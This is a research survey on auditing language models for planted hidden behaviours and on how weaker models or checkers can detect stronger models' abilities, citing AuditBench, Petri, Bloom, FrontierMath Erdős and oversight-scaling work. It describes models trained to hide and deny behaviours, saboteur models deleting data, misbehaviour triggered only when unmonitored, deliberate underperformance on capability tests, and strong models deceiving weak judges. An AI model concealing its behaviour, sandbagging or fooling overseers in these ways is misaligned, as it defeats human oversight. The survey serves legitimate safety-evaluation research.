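
Human checks and statistical tests can show that a reported failure is false, but they can't reveal a failure that the probing model never reported. To estimate how much a method misses, researchers plant a faulty behaviour in the target model, through training or instructions, and hide it from whoever investigates the model. The detection rate is the share of investigations that name the planted behaviour.

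For example, someone could train a travel assistant to recommend one hotel chain whenever a user mentions Lisbon, then run 50 investigations. If 10 of them identify the hotel chain, the detection rate is 20%. Running the same investigations on an unaltered assistant shows how often they report a bias nobody planted. The result depends on what the investigator is told at the start, since "does this model favour a hotel chain?" is a much easier question than "is anything wrong with this model?"

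### Anthropic's three auditing agents

The first tests of this kind used human investigators. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four research teams examined a model without knowing its hidden aim, which was to get high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. Three teams found it. A person can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a probing model can repeat it with no memory of earlier attempts.

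Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three agents for this work. The first, an investigator, played the same game. It could talk to the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. The agent found the hidden aim in 13% of single investigations, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to the agent's success, and an outside tester may have neither. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be too optimistic.

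The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours without being given a description of any of them, which makes it the closest of the three to open-ended discovery. But it did so by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person still has to read.

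### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

One hidden aim and ten behaviours are too few to compare methods with much confidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, one for every combination of two ways to plant it and two ways to hide it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in many conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only when a particular subject comes up.

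The first way to plant a behaviour is to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second is to train it on 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. The trained model then shows the behaviour when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues used automated attacks to extract such confessions, then had a language model rewrite the answers to remove the confessions. They trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions. The KTO models confessed less often. All 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model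 did.

### What the investigator found

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It could always set the target model's instructions and chat with it, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and a judge model counted the investigation as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each target model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648.

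Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text from the target model. With prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the next user message instead of a reply. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results.

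| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering changes the target model's internal activity while it answers, here to try to make it more honest. Other tools that read the model's internals helped on some targets, but none matched the scaffolded tools overall.

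How Sheshadri and colleagues planted and hid the behaviour affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then trained to imitate the rewritten answers, but only 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then with KTO. For the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

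Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but those models had trained on raw documents describing their own behaviour, so asking them to continue raw text may lead them to reproduce parts of those documents. A model that acquired a behaviour by accident would usually not have trained on such documents. The 22.2% is probably a safer guide to what an investigator would find in an unfamiliar model, though nobody knows which training method best represents natural faults.

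Even this figure may overstate the investigator's ability, because it was allowed ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. A list of common faults such as flattery, excessive agreement and self-promotion would match several of the 14 behaviours without any investigation. A safety team given the same list would have to check all ten guesses, and at least nine could be false discoveries.

### Why a useful tool may not help

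Sheshadri and colleagues also tested many of the tools without the investigator, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test barely helped the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

One is that the investigator often didn't use the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. The scaffolded versions avoid this by writing the varied prompts automatically.

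A tool can also distract the investigator. In runs where it read the Petri summaries, the investigator questioned the target about a third as often as in runs with chat only, and in half of them it used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries came from Petri runs that used its standard opening instructions, many of which concern sabotage. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

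Finally, the investigator sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour was to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for sycophancy. In another case, the target model's hidden habit was to write programs that gave the right output only for the known test cases. An interpretability tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

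A tool can also help the investigator find a behaviour it would otherwise miss. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely noticed this with chat alone. With scaffolded user sampling, the target model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the target treated staff from different companies. The investigator then named the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another.

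### Bloom's test: a named behaviour

Bloom had an easier task because it starts with a description of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues took ten quirks from Anthropic's work on auditing agents and instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 to show one of them. For each quirk, they ran 50 rollouts on the instructed model and 50 on the same model without the instructions. Neither the probing model nor the judge saw the instructions.

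Bloom gave the instructed model a clearly higher score for nine of the ten quirks, and example transcripts made no noticeable difference. The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so there was no gap to detect and Bloom may have measured both models correctly.

Bloom's score of nine out of ten shows that it can confirm a suspected behaviour, at least when the target model has explicit instructions to misbehave. The score doesn't show how often Bloom, or any other tool, would have identified that behaviour as something to test for.

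### What repeated runs add

If one investigation has a chance $p$ of finding a behaviour, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent investigations finds it is

$$P(\text{found at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 20% and $n$ = 16, this is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. A method that misses the behaviour in four out of five runs would then seem nearly certain to find it at least once in 16 runs.

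However, the 20% is usually an average over many behaviours, and some of them are much harder to find than others. Suppose a method finds two of ten behaviours in 90% of runs and the other eight in 2.5%:

| Behaviours | Found in one run | Found in at least one of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two easy ones | 90% | almost 100% |
| Eight hard ones | 2.5% | 33% |
| **Average of all ten** | **20%** | **47%** |

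The average for one run is still 20%, but 16 runs now find fewer than half of the behaviours. If the probing model never asks about the eight hard ones, the share found stays at 20% however many runs there are. Runs of the same model share such blind spots, so 97% is an upper limit for a method that averages 20% per run.

AuditBench shows that detection rates can vary widely with both the behaviour and the method. With chat alone, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Dividing runs between two methods can therefore find more behaviours than using only the better one.

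The rise from 13% to 42% in Anthropic's game is also smaller than the formula predicts. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of being correct, would have a 43% chance of including a correct answer, and Anthropic combined many. Either the runs tended to make the same mistakes or the agent that combined them sometimes failed to recognise the right answer.

### Recognising the right answer among the wrong ones

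More runs also produce more false reports. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in one small Llama model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. For the owl preference, they instructed one copy of the model to name the owl as its favourite animal, then trained an uninstructed copy to match the first copy's word probabilities on number sequences. The training text never mentioned owls, but the preference carried over. The resulting models often showed the planted preference when asked about animals or soft drinks, and almost never otherwise.

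In 30 sessions per model, Petri named the preference for owls in 37% of sessions and the preference for Fanta in 33%. The AuditBench investigator named them in 13% and 17%. Petri had an advantage because it was instructed to look for a hidden preference, though it was not told the subject.

About a quarter of the sessions reported a bias towards nuclear energy, which Talaei and colleagues had not planted. At that rate, 16 independent sessions would have a 99% chance of producing at least one such report, so a single positive session is not enough to flag a model. Talaei and colleagues instead count how many sessions reach the same conclusion, which helps, but 25% is not far below Petri's rates for the real preferences. The bias could even be a real trait of the original Llama model, since it appeared with both targets. Running the same sessions on the original would help settle this.

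Talaei and colleagues made the planted preferences easier to detect by attaching a small trainable component to the original model and training it to imitate the suspect one. The component had too little capacity to copy every difference, and in these experiments it exaggerated the planted preference. Petri then detected the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 100%. The method requires access to both the original model and the suspect one.

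Summarising results can also hide evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. They did not train the saboteurs to resist detection. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 opening instructions. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who also read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

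The individual transcript summaries had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall summary omitted it, and the average scores barely changed. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 out of 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.08, which is easy to miss among other differences. The harmless versions in this test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the comparison harder. The automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

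### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Training on a narrow set of examples can leave clear traces inside a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults which emerge gradually may be more diffuse. The investigator also usually knows that there is something to find. But researchers often train the target model to deny the planted behaviour, and a model may not deny a natural fault. The detection rate for planted behaviours could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones.

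Researchers can also plant only behaviours they have thought of. The 14 in AuditBench are a sample of faults researchers already worry about, so testing on them gives little evidence of how well a method finds faults nobody has imagined.

A hidden behaviour can be very hard to bring out without its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. One model, for example, left out obvious dangers when giving advice. They tried ten prompting attacks, with 100 responses per model for each, and could not tell the misbehaving models from five well-behaved controls.

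They then trained each model briefly on open examples of the bad behaviour, while letting only a small fraction $p$ of the adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it everywhere. Their measure is

$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

where $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after this limited training and $e(1)$ is the same score after training with all the parameters free. With about 5% of the parameters, the models with a hidden behaviour picked it up faster than their controls. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they came from.

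The method also worked on natural behaviours. An earlier large search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code that it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two. This is encouraging, but a failed prompt search doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent, so the correct answer is not known for natural behaviours as it is for planted ones. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. Like Bloom, the method also needs someone to name the behaviour first.

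### Planting a capability instead

Almost all these tests plant propensities, such as flattery or sabotage. A few experiments hide something closer to an ability. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses models that withhold a piece of knowledge. Kane and colleagues describe other work in which Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to use an ability only when the prompt contained a password. After a small amount of further training, the models used the ability without the password. Related experiments use models that deliberately underperform.

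These experiments mostly test whether someone can bring out knowledge or an ability they already suspect. To test open-ended discovery, researchers would need to hide an unusual skill in a model, such as reading an obscure cipher, and give the probing model no hint. Finding such a skill is probably harder than finding a propensity, because a flattering model flatters in many conversations, while the ability to read a cipher shows only when a task uses that cipher.

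## Can a probing model discover abilities it does not have?

A probing model that can't read an obscure cipher could still discover that a target model can. It only has to think of giving the target a message in the cipher to translate, and then tell whether the translation is right.

Discovering an ability involves three steps: thinking of a task, solving it and checking the solution. The probing model has to think of the task and check the solution, but only the target has to solve it. This matters because developers most want to explore their newest model, which may well be stronger than any other model they could probe it with.

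People often ask questions they can't answer. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and other mathematicians are still working through them. He didn't need to know the solutions to ask good questions, and his colleagues could usually tell when somebody had solved a problem.

### Checking an answer without being able to find it

The simplest method is to start from the answer. A probing model can multiply 10,007 by 10,009 to get 100,160,063, then ask the target which two whole numbers above 1 give that product. Both numbers are prime, so only one pair is right. Multiplying them is quick, but someone who tried dividing the product by each prime in order would reach 10,007 on the 1,230th attempt. The cipher task also starts from the answer. The probing model writes a sentence, a program encrypts it, and the target has to recover it.

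A question built like this can contain a shortcut that the probing model missed. Here, 100,160,063 is one less than 10,008 squared, and a target that uses this fact can factor it at once. Its success would be weak evidence that it can factor large numbers in general, so two primes further apart would make a better question. Many tasks also can't be built backwards, such as designing an experiment, because nobody can start from a good design and turn it into a research question.

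Another method is to check answers with software. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe problems with a "generator–verifier gap", whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, collects unsolved mathematics problems of this kind and writes a checking program for each. Some of these programs only put the model's numbers into an equation and test whether they satisfy it.

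Such programs can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs did not detect correct solutions reliably enough. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties but usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept. A model's failure on one of these problems is therefore not evidence about its ability.

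The probing model can also use facts that the target doesn't have. AutoBencher did this with Wikipedia articles, and a tester could do the same with the result of an unpublished experiment. The target would predict the result, and the probing model would only have to compare the prediction with the actual result. For this to work, somebody has to know the fact already. The target also must not have seen it in training, or the task will test memory instead of reasoning.

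If nobody has an answer, the tester can still compare several targets' answers with one another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a method called peer prediction, which economists designed to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is, both before and after it reads another model's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ earns

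$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

and its total adds up these amounts over all the other answers and all the weaker models doing the predicting.

In the night train example, the weak model gives a 40% chance that model B will answer 03:25 before it reads anything. It then reads model A's answer, which gives 03:25 with an explanation of the clock change, and raises the chance to 80%. If B did answer 03:25, A gains log 2, or about 0.69. If A had written something misleading that lowered the chance to 20%, it would have lost the same amount.

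Qiu and colleagues prove that, when all the models start from the same expectations, no model can gain by being the only one to answer dishonestly. When expectations differ, the result holds approximately if the models are numerous and varied enough. But an honest answer can still be mistaken. The research on correlated errors found that models often share mistakes, and a shared mistake is easy to predict and can earn a good score.

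This method also has difficulty with rare abilities. If only one target can read the cipher, its translation won't help much in predicting the others' guesses. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can, in principle, help predict where the others will go wrong. That seems plausible for a tricky sum, but less so for a text the others can't read at all.

### Mathematics that nobody had solved

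Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that testers can detect an ability they lack. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or studied and that no one had settled by August. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. The software accepts a submission only if it proves the exact conjecture, or its negation, without extra assumptions.

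Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other models settled none. The people who built the test could not have solved either problem, yet they could be confident of the result.

Software can check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's developers and users checked it within about a day, using several independent checking programs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of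 code, called the kernel, checks each step by applying basic rules of logic. The kernel can do this even though it couldn't have discovered any of the proof.

Someone still has to check that the Lean code means what people think it means. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the paper and the proof did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the checker's result was probably correct for the code, but it did not verify the paper. A probing model that writes its own formal statements could similarly produce a sound proof of the wrong claim.

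These examples test checking answers much more than coming up with questions. Erdős posed the questions, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, chose the 68 from 652 open problems. Bloom has criticised using the whole catalogue as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI systems solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. A probing model that invented its own conjectures could easily produce thousands like these and miss the important ones.

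### A weaker model may not think of the task

A probing model can't test an ability it doesn't know about. A model that has never encountered ciphers won't write a task that uses one. A probing model may also know too little about protein design or contract law to tell which tasks in those fields would be revealing. Better checking doesn't help, because if a task is never set, there is no answer to check.

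A probing model may be able to discover abilities it lacks, because thinking of a task usually takes much less knowledge than solving it. For example, anyone who can multiply can ask for the factors of a large number. The target can also supply ideas. In AuditBench, one investigator discovered a planted behaviour after the target had written messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. A weak probing model could prompt a strong target to list tasks that it can do but earlier models couldn't, then test each claim.

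That reply answers only part of the objection. The target may fail to identify its own abilities or may conceal them. A task also has to be specific to be useful. "Design a protein" is easy to think of, but writing a version with a clear success condition requires some knowledge of proteins. This objection has the least complete answer of those raised against using a weaker probing model.

### A right answer may look wrong

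Lu and colleagues justify their use of a judge model on the grounds that recognising a solution is often easier than producing one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) raises a doubt about this. It proposes that models learn to generate good output more readily than they learn to understand it, whereas people usually find generation harder. It tests understanding by asking a model to pick the right answer from several candidates or to answer questions about its own output.

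The claim is that a model understands less than one would expect of a person who could write equally well. Such a model could still find most answers easier to check than to produce, but the claim does imply that a fluent probing model may be a poor judge. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) includes an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then marked the same answer wrong, and another in which it gave a wrong answer and marked it correct. GPT-4 is now old, and two examples don't give an error rate, but they show that a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it.

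When the judge in a discovery loop rejects a right answer, the archive omits an ability and lists a weakness in its place. This error is most likely at the limits of the judge's knowledge, which is also where the target's most surprising answers would be.

One reply is to measure how often the judge errs and correct for it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of the target's performance instead of treating every verdict as true. The basic arithmetic is simple. If the judge passes a share $h$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and passes a share $q$ of all answers, the share that are really right is

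$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{h - f}$$

If the judge passes 70% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones and 35% of the target's answers overall, the target's real success rate is (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20), or 30%.

This corrects the average over many answers but can't identify which ones were right, and a discovery run is often meant to find a single remarkable success. The tester also has to know $h$ and $f$, and estimating them requires tasks with known answers. If the judge does worse on harder tasks, as it did in the survey of GPT-4o's tasks, rates measured on easy tasks will be misleading. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* can use different error rates for different kinds of output, but someone still has to obtain the rates for each kind.

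### A wrong answer may look right

A strong target may also persuade a weaker judge to accept a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues found that judge models did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the models being tested were over 100 times larger than the predicting model. These sizes are parameter counts, which are only a rough guide to ability.

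Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They treat it as a contest between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. If $E_G$ is the overseer's rating and $E_H$ the opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

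With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one contest, which may not follow general ability closely. Engels and colleagues model a player's skill as flat until the player is able enough to play at all, then rising with general ability, then flat again when further ability makes no difference. At noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one has more general ability. Similarly, with a good check, extra ability doesn't help the target get a wrong answer accepted. If the target gives a wrong pair of factors, multiplying them on a calculator will reveal the error, however persuasive the target is.

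In one of their contests, debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks a side. On questions about common misconceptions, judges with more general ability did better, but more able debaters were not harder to judge. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth neither side's skill changed much with general ability. Debate is therefore a reasonable response to the worry about persuasion, because an opponent can point out a flaw that the judge would have missed.

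The absolute success rates are less encouraging. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three contests. These estimates already include a chain of intermediate overseers where that helps. The debate rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin in a single two-sided debate. Engels and colleagues add that capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

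However, an overseer that is weak overall can still be good at specific tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites research in which feedback from small, specialised checkers improved a stronger model in some respect. For capability discovery, several narrow checks may be more useful than one general judge. The loop could then report successes that passed a narrow check separately from those that only a judge model approved.

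### Why finding nothing proves little

For a run to find an ability, the probing model has to set a suitable task, the target has to show the ability, and the check has to recognise it. If these have probabilities $c$, $e$ and $v$, each given that the previous step succeeded, the chance of finding an ability that the target really has is

$$d = c\,e\,v$$

Suppose a tester thinks beforehand that the target has some ability with probability $\pi$. If the run finds nothing, and the method never reports abilities that aren't there, the probability falls to

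$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

With $c$ = 50%, $e$ = 70% and $v$ = 80%, $d$ is 28%. A tester who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the target model had the ability would lower that estimate to about 42% after an unsuccessful run. The estimate would fall to 39% if the check were perfect, or to 31% if the probing model were certain to set a suitable task.

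GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős problems depended heavily on elicitation. After the benchmark run, Epoch AI gave the same version of the model more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it settled five of the conjectures instead of two. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut those attempts off before they succeeded. One of these problems cost $405 in one successful attempt and $1,384 in another. For the other two, only one attempt in three succeeded.

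The extra work raised the total cost from roughly $20,000 for the original run to over $220,000, and most of the attempts still failed. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra could have solved the 12 of these that it had failed to solve, but a tester could not have concluded from its failures that AI was unable to solve them.

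A strict check can hide an ability, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. One OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the solution relied on a result that the Lean library didn't contain. Although requiring a formal proof nearly eliminates false discoveries, it misses models that can do the mathematics but not the programming.

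### When the target holds back

More attempts and larger budgets may not help if the target underperforms on purpose. A model that recognises a capability test could give wrong answers or stop just short of a solution, and a deliberate mistake can look the same as a genuine one. A weaker probing model has trouble telling them apart because it can't judge which mistakes are natural on a task it can't do.

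Deliberate failures could also misdirect the search. In Automated Capability Discovery, new tasks branch off from ones the target solved. If the target deliberately failed the first few cipher tasks, the probing model would be less likely to set harder ones, and the archive would contain little about ciphers.

A model's answers sometimes reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. A model that gets 5 of 100 four-option questions right, when guessing would give about 25, must know many of the answers to avoid them. Solving hard problems while failing easier ones of the same kind is also suspicious. But a model that understood these signs could avoid showing them by failing at a plausible rate.

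Further training is a stronger remedy, and it has already brought out abilities that researchers had locked behind a password. It normally requires correct examples, which a tester doesn't have for an ability beyond the probing model. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation addresses this by studying whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can outperform the weaker model. In a related experiment, Qiu and colleagues used rewards from peer prediction to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when the model calculating the rewards had only 135 million parameters. A model that resisted further training might respond differently, though.

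If the check is sound, a model can hide its ability to factor a number by giving wrong answers, but it can't fake that ability. Successes are therefore good evidence even if the target is trying to mislead the tester, while failures may be very weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

### An experiment with probing models of different strengths

The experiments on free exploration can't show how far beyond its own abilities a weaker model can probe, because no main pairing in Automated Capability Discovery used a clearly weaker model to probe a stronger one. AC/DC can't show this either, because it discards tasks that all its current models fail.

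A better experiment would keep one target fixed and vary the probing model, from much weaker than the target to somewhat stronger. Beforehand, a separate team would list the target's abilities, using expert help, generous budgets and further training. The list should include narrow skills the team had trained into the target, such as the cipher, and skills it had confirmed the weaker probing models lack. To measure false discoveries, the team would also list some plausible abilities that the target doesn't have, as far as the team could establish.

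Every probing model would get the same budget and several runs, without seeing either list. For each ability, the experimenters would record whether the probing model set a suitable task, whether the target solved it and whether the check accepted the solution. They would then mark the solutions again with trusted answer keys, to separate failures to think of a suitable task from failures to check the solution correctly.

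If weak probing models set the right tasks but marked the answers badly, developers could keep using these models with better checks. If they never set the right tasks, developers would need stronger probing models or human experts to suggest tasks. Some probing models might also find real abilities missing from the list, so people would have to investigate any unlisted ability a model reported before counting it as false.

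## Comparisons with tests designed by people

Developers already have benchmarks and human testers, so they need to know what a probing model would add. A study that answered this would have to do four things:

- Give people and the probing model the same target model, with the same tools and settings.
- Give both the same budget. The $450 that GPT-4o's exploration of itself cost would pay for nine hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour.
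- Have someone who took no part in the search confirm each finding with new questions.
- Check that no existing test would have revealed it.

A fair comparison should cover the existing tests' detailed results as well as their scores, and analyse them as carefully as the new results. If a model's only two mistakes on a travel benchmark are about clock changes, for example, anyone who reads them can find the pattern without a probing model.

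### AutoBencher's harder topics

AutoBencher searches for topics on which models do poorly. In 2024, Li and colleagues reported that the best model's error rate was 22 percentage points higher on its benchmarks than on existing ones. The existing benchmarks for history, economics and science were sets of questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues ran a check that comes close to independent confirmation. They gave online crowdworkers the topics AutoBencher had chosen and access to Wikipedia, and asked for about 50 challenging questions on each topic. The table shows the best model's error rate on each set.

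| Subject | Existing benchmark | AutoBencher's questions | People's questions on AutoBencher's topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10% | 44% | 27% |
| Economics | 6% | 32% | 13% |
| Science | 40% | 48% | 27% |
| **Average** | **19%** | **41%** | **22%** |

When people wrote the questions, the average gap between the new topics and the existing benchmarks fell from about 23 points to about 4. Most of the extra difficulty therefore came from how AutoBencher wrote its questions, not from the topics. Some of its questions were hard for a bad reason, like the one about a carbon isotope ratio "below normal". Crowdworkers may also write easier questions than experts would.

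The topics did better on novelty, which measures how poorly a model's existing scores predict its rank on the new questions. Average novelty was 0.13 for the existing benchmarks, 0.40 for AutoBencher's questions and 0.30 for the crowdworkers' questions. More than half of the gain over the existing benchmarks remained when crowdworkers wrote the questions, and Li and colleagues conclude that the topics reveal new patterns.

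The specific gaps held up less well. Gemini Pro was still weak on Fordism, ranking 15th of 17 models on the crowdworkers' questions, compared with an average rank of 6th on existing economics tests. AutoBencher had also placed it 16th on secret societies and 14th on the Permian extinction, but it came 8th and 5th on the human-written questions, close to its usual ranks. OpenChat-3.5's surprising strength on Fordism also disappeared, with its rank falling from near the top to 7th.

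Chance probably explains some of these changes. On AutoBencher's economics questions, 13 of the 17 models scored between 55% and 67%, so a few answers could move a model several places in the ranking. Still, only one of Gemini Pro's three apparent weaknesses had good support.

The same models answered all the questions, but the tests had very different budgets and aims. An AutoBencher run costs about $15, while Li and colleagues note that datasets written by experts often cost thousands of dollars. MMLU came out in 2021 and was not designed to find the weaknesses of models released years later. Those models may also have seen its questions in training, which would make the test look easier than it is.

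People also rated the importance of the economics questions. They gave AutoBencher's questions a slightly higher average rating than MMLU's, but judged 10% of AutoBencher's to have no importance, compared with 2% of MMLU's. A search for topics that existing tests leave out will sometimes find topics that were left out because there was no reason to test them.

### ProbeLLM's failures and the benchmarks' failures

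Huang and colleagues compared the failures found by ProbeLLM, the tree search for failures, with those found by existing benchmarks, because error rates don't show whether two sets of questions reveal the same weaknesses. For each of several target models, they mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and ran the grouping software on the mixture. If a group contained failures from both sources, they counted it as a weakness that both revealed.

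Only a small share of the groups were mixed, and many contained only ProbeLLM's failures. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method covers most of the failure modes visible in the benchmarks and finds many others. Their comparison tests coverage better than AutoBencher's because it treats old and new failures the same way.

But failures can fall into separate groups for reasons unrelated to the target model's weaknesses. GPT-5.2 wrote ProbeLLM's questions and other authors wrote the benchmarks, so software may be able to tell the two sets apart by their embeddings, as with the model-written questions about power-seeking. Failures with the same cause could then end up in different groups because their questions differ in style or subject. Someone could test this by having GPT-5.2 reword the benchmark questions before grouping them.

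Human review also only partly confirmed ProbeLLM's results. Reviewers judged about 94% of its questions answerable and 96% unambiguous, and 94% of its reference answers correct. If 6% of all the reference answers are wrong, about 15% of the failures recorded for DeepSeek V3.2 would be false. Reviewing the questions also doesn't show whether the same weakness would appear on new questions written by people.

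Each question cost less than 10 cents, so the 500 questions for one target model cost less than $50. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the results with what human testers could find in the same model for $50.

A further experiment offers indirect evidence that existing benchmarks miss some abilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mix of failures ProbeLLM had found and questions the models had answered correctly. The models improved on difficult ProbeLLM questions, but their scores on the existing benchmarks barely changed. Huang and colleagues take the steady scores as a sign that the training did no harm. The results also suggest that a model can gain or lose these abilities without its benchmark scores visibly changing, although the training may partly have taught the models to handle GPT-5.2's style of question.

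### Practice against the target model

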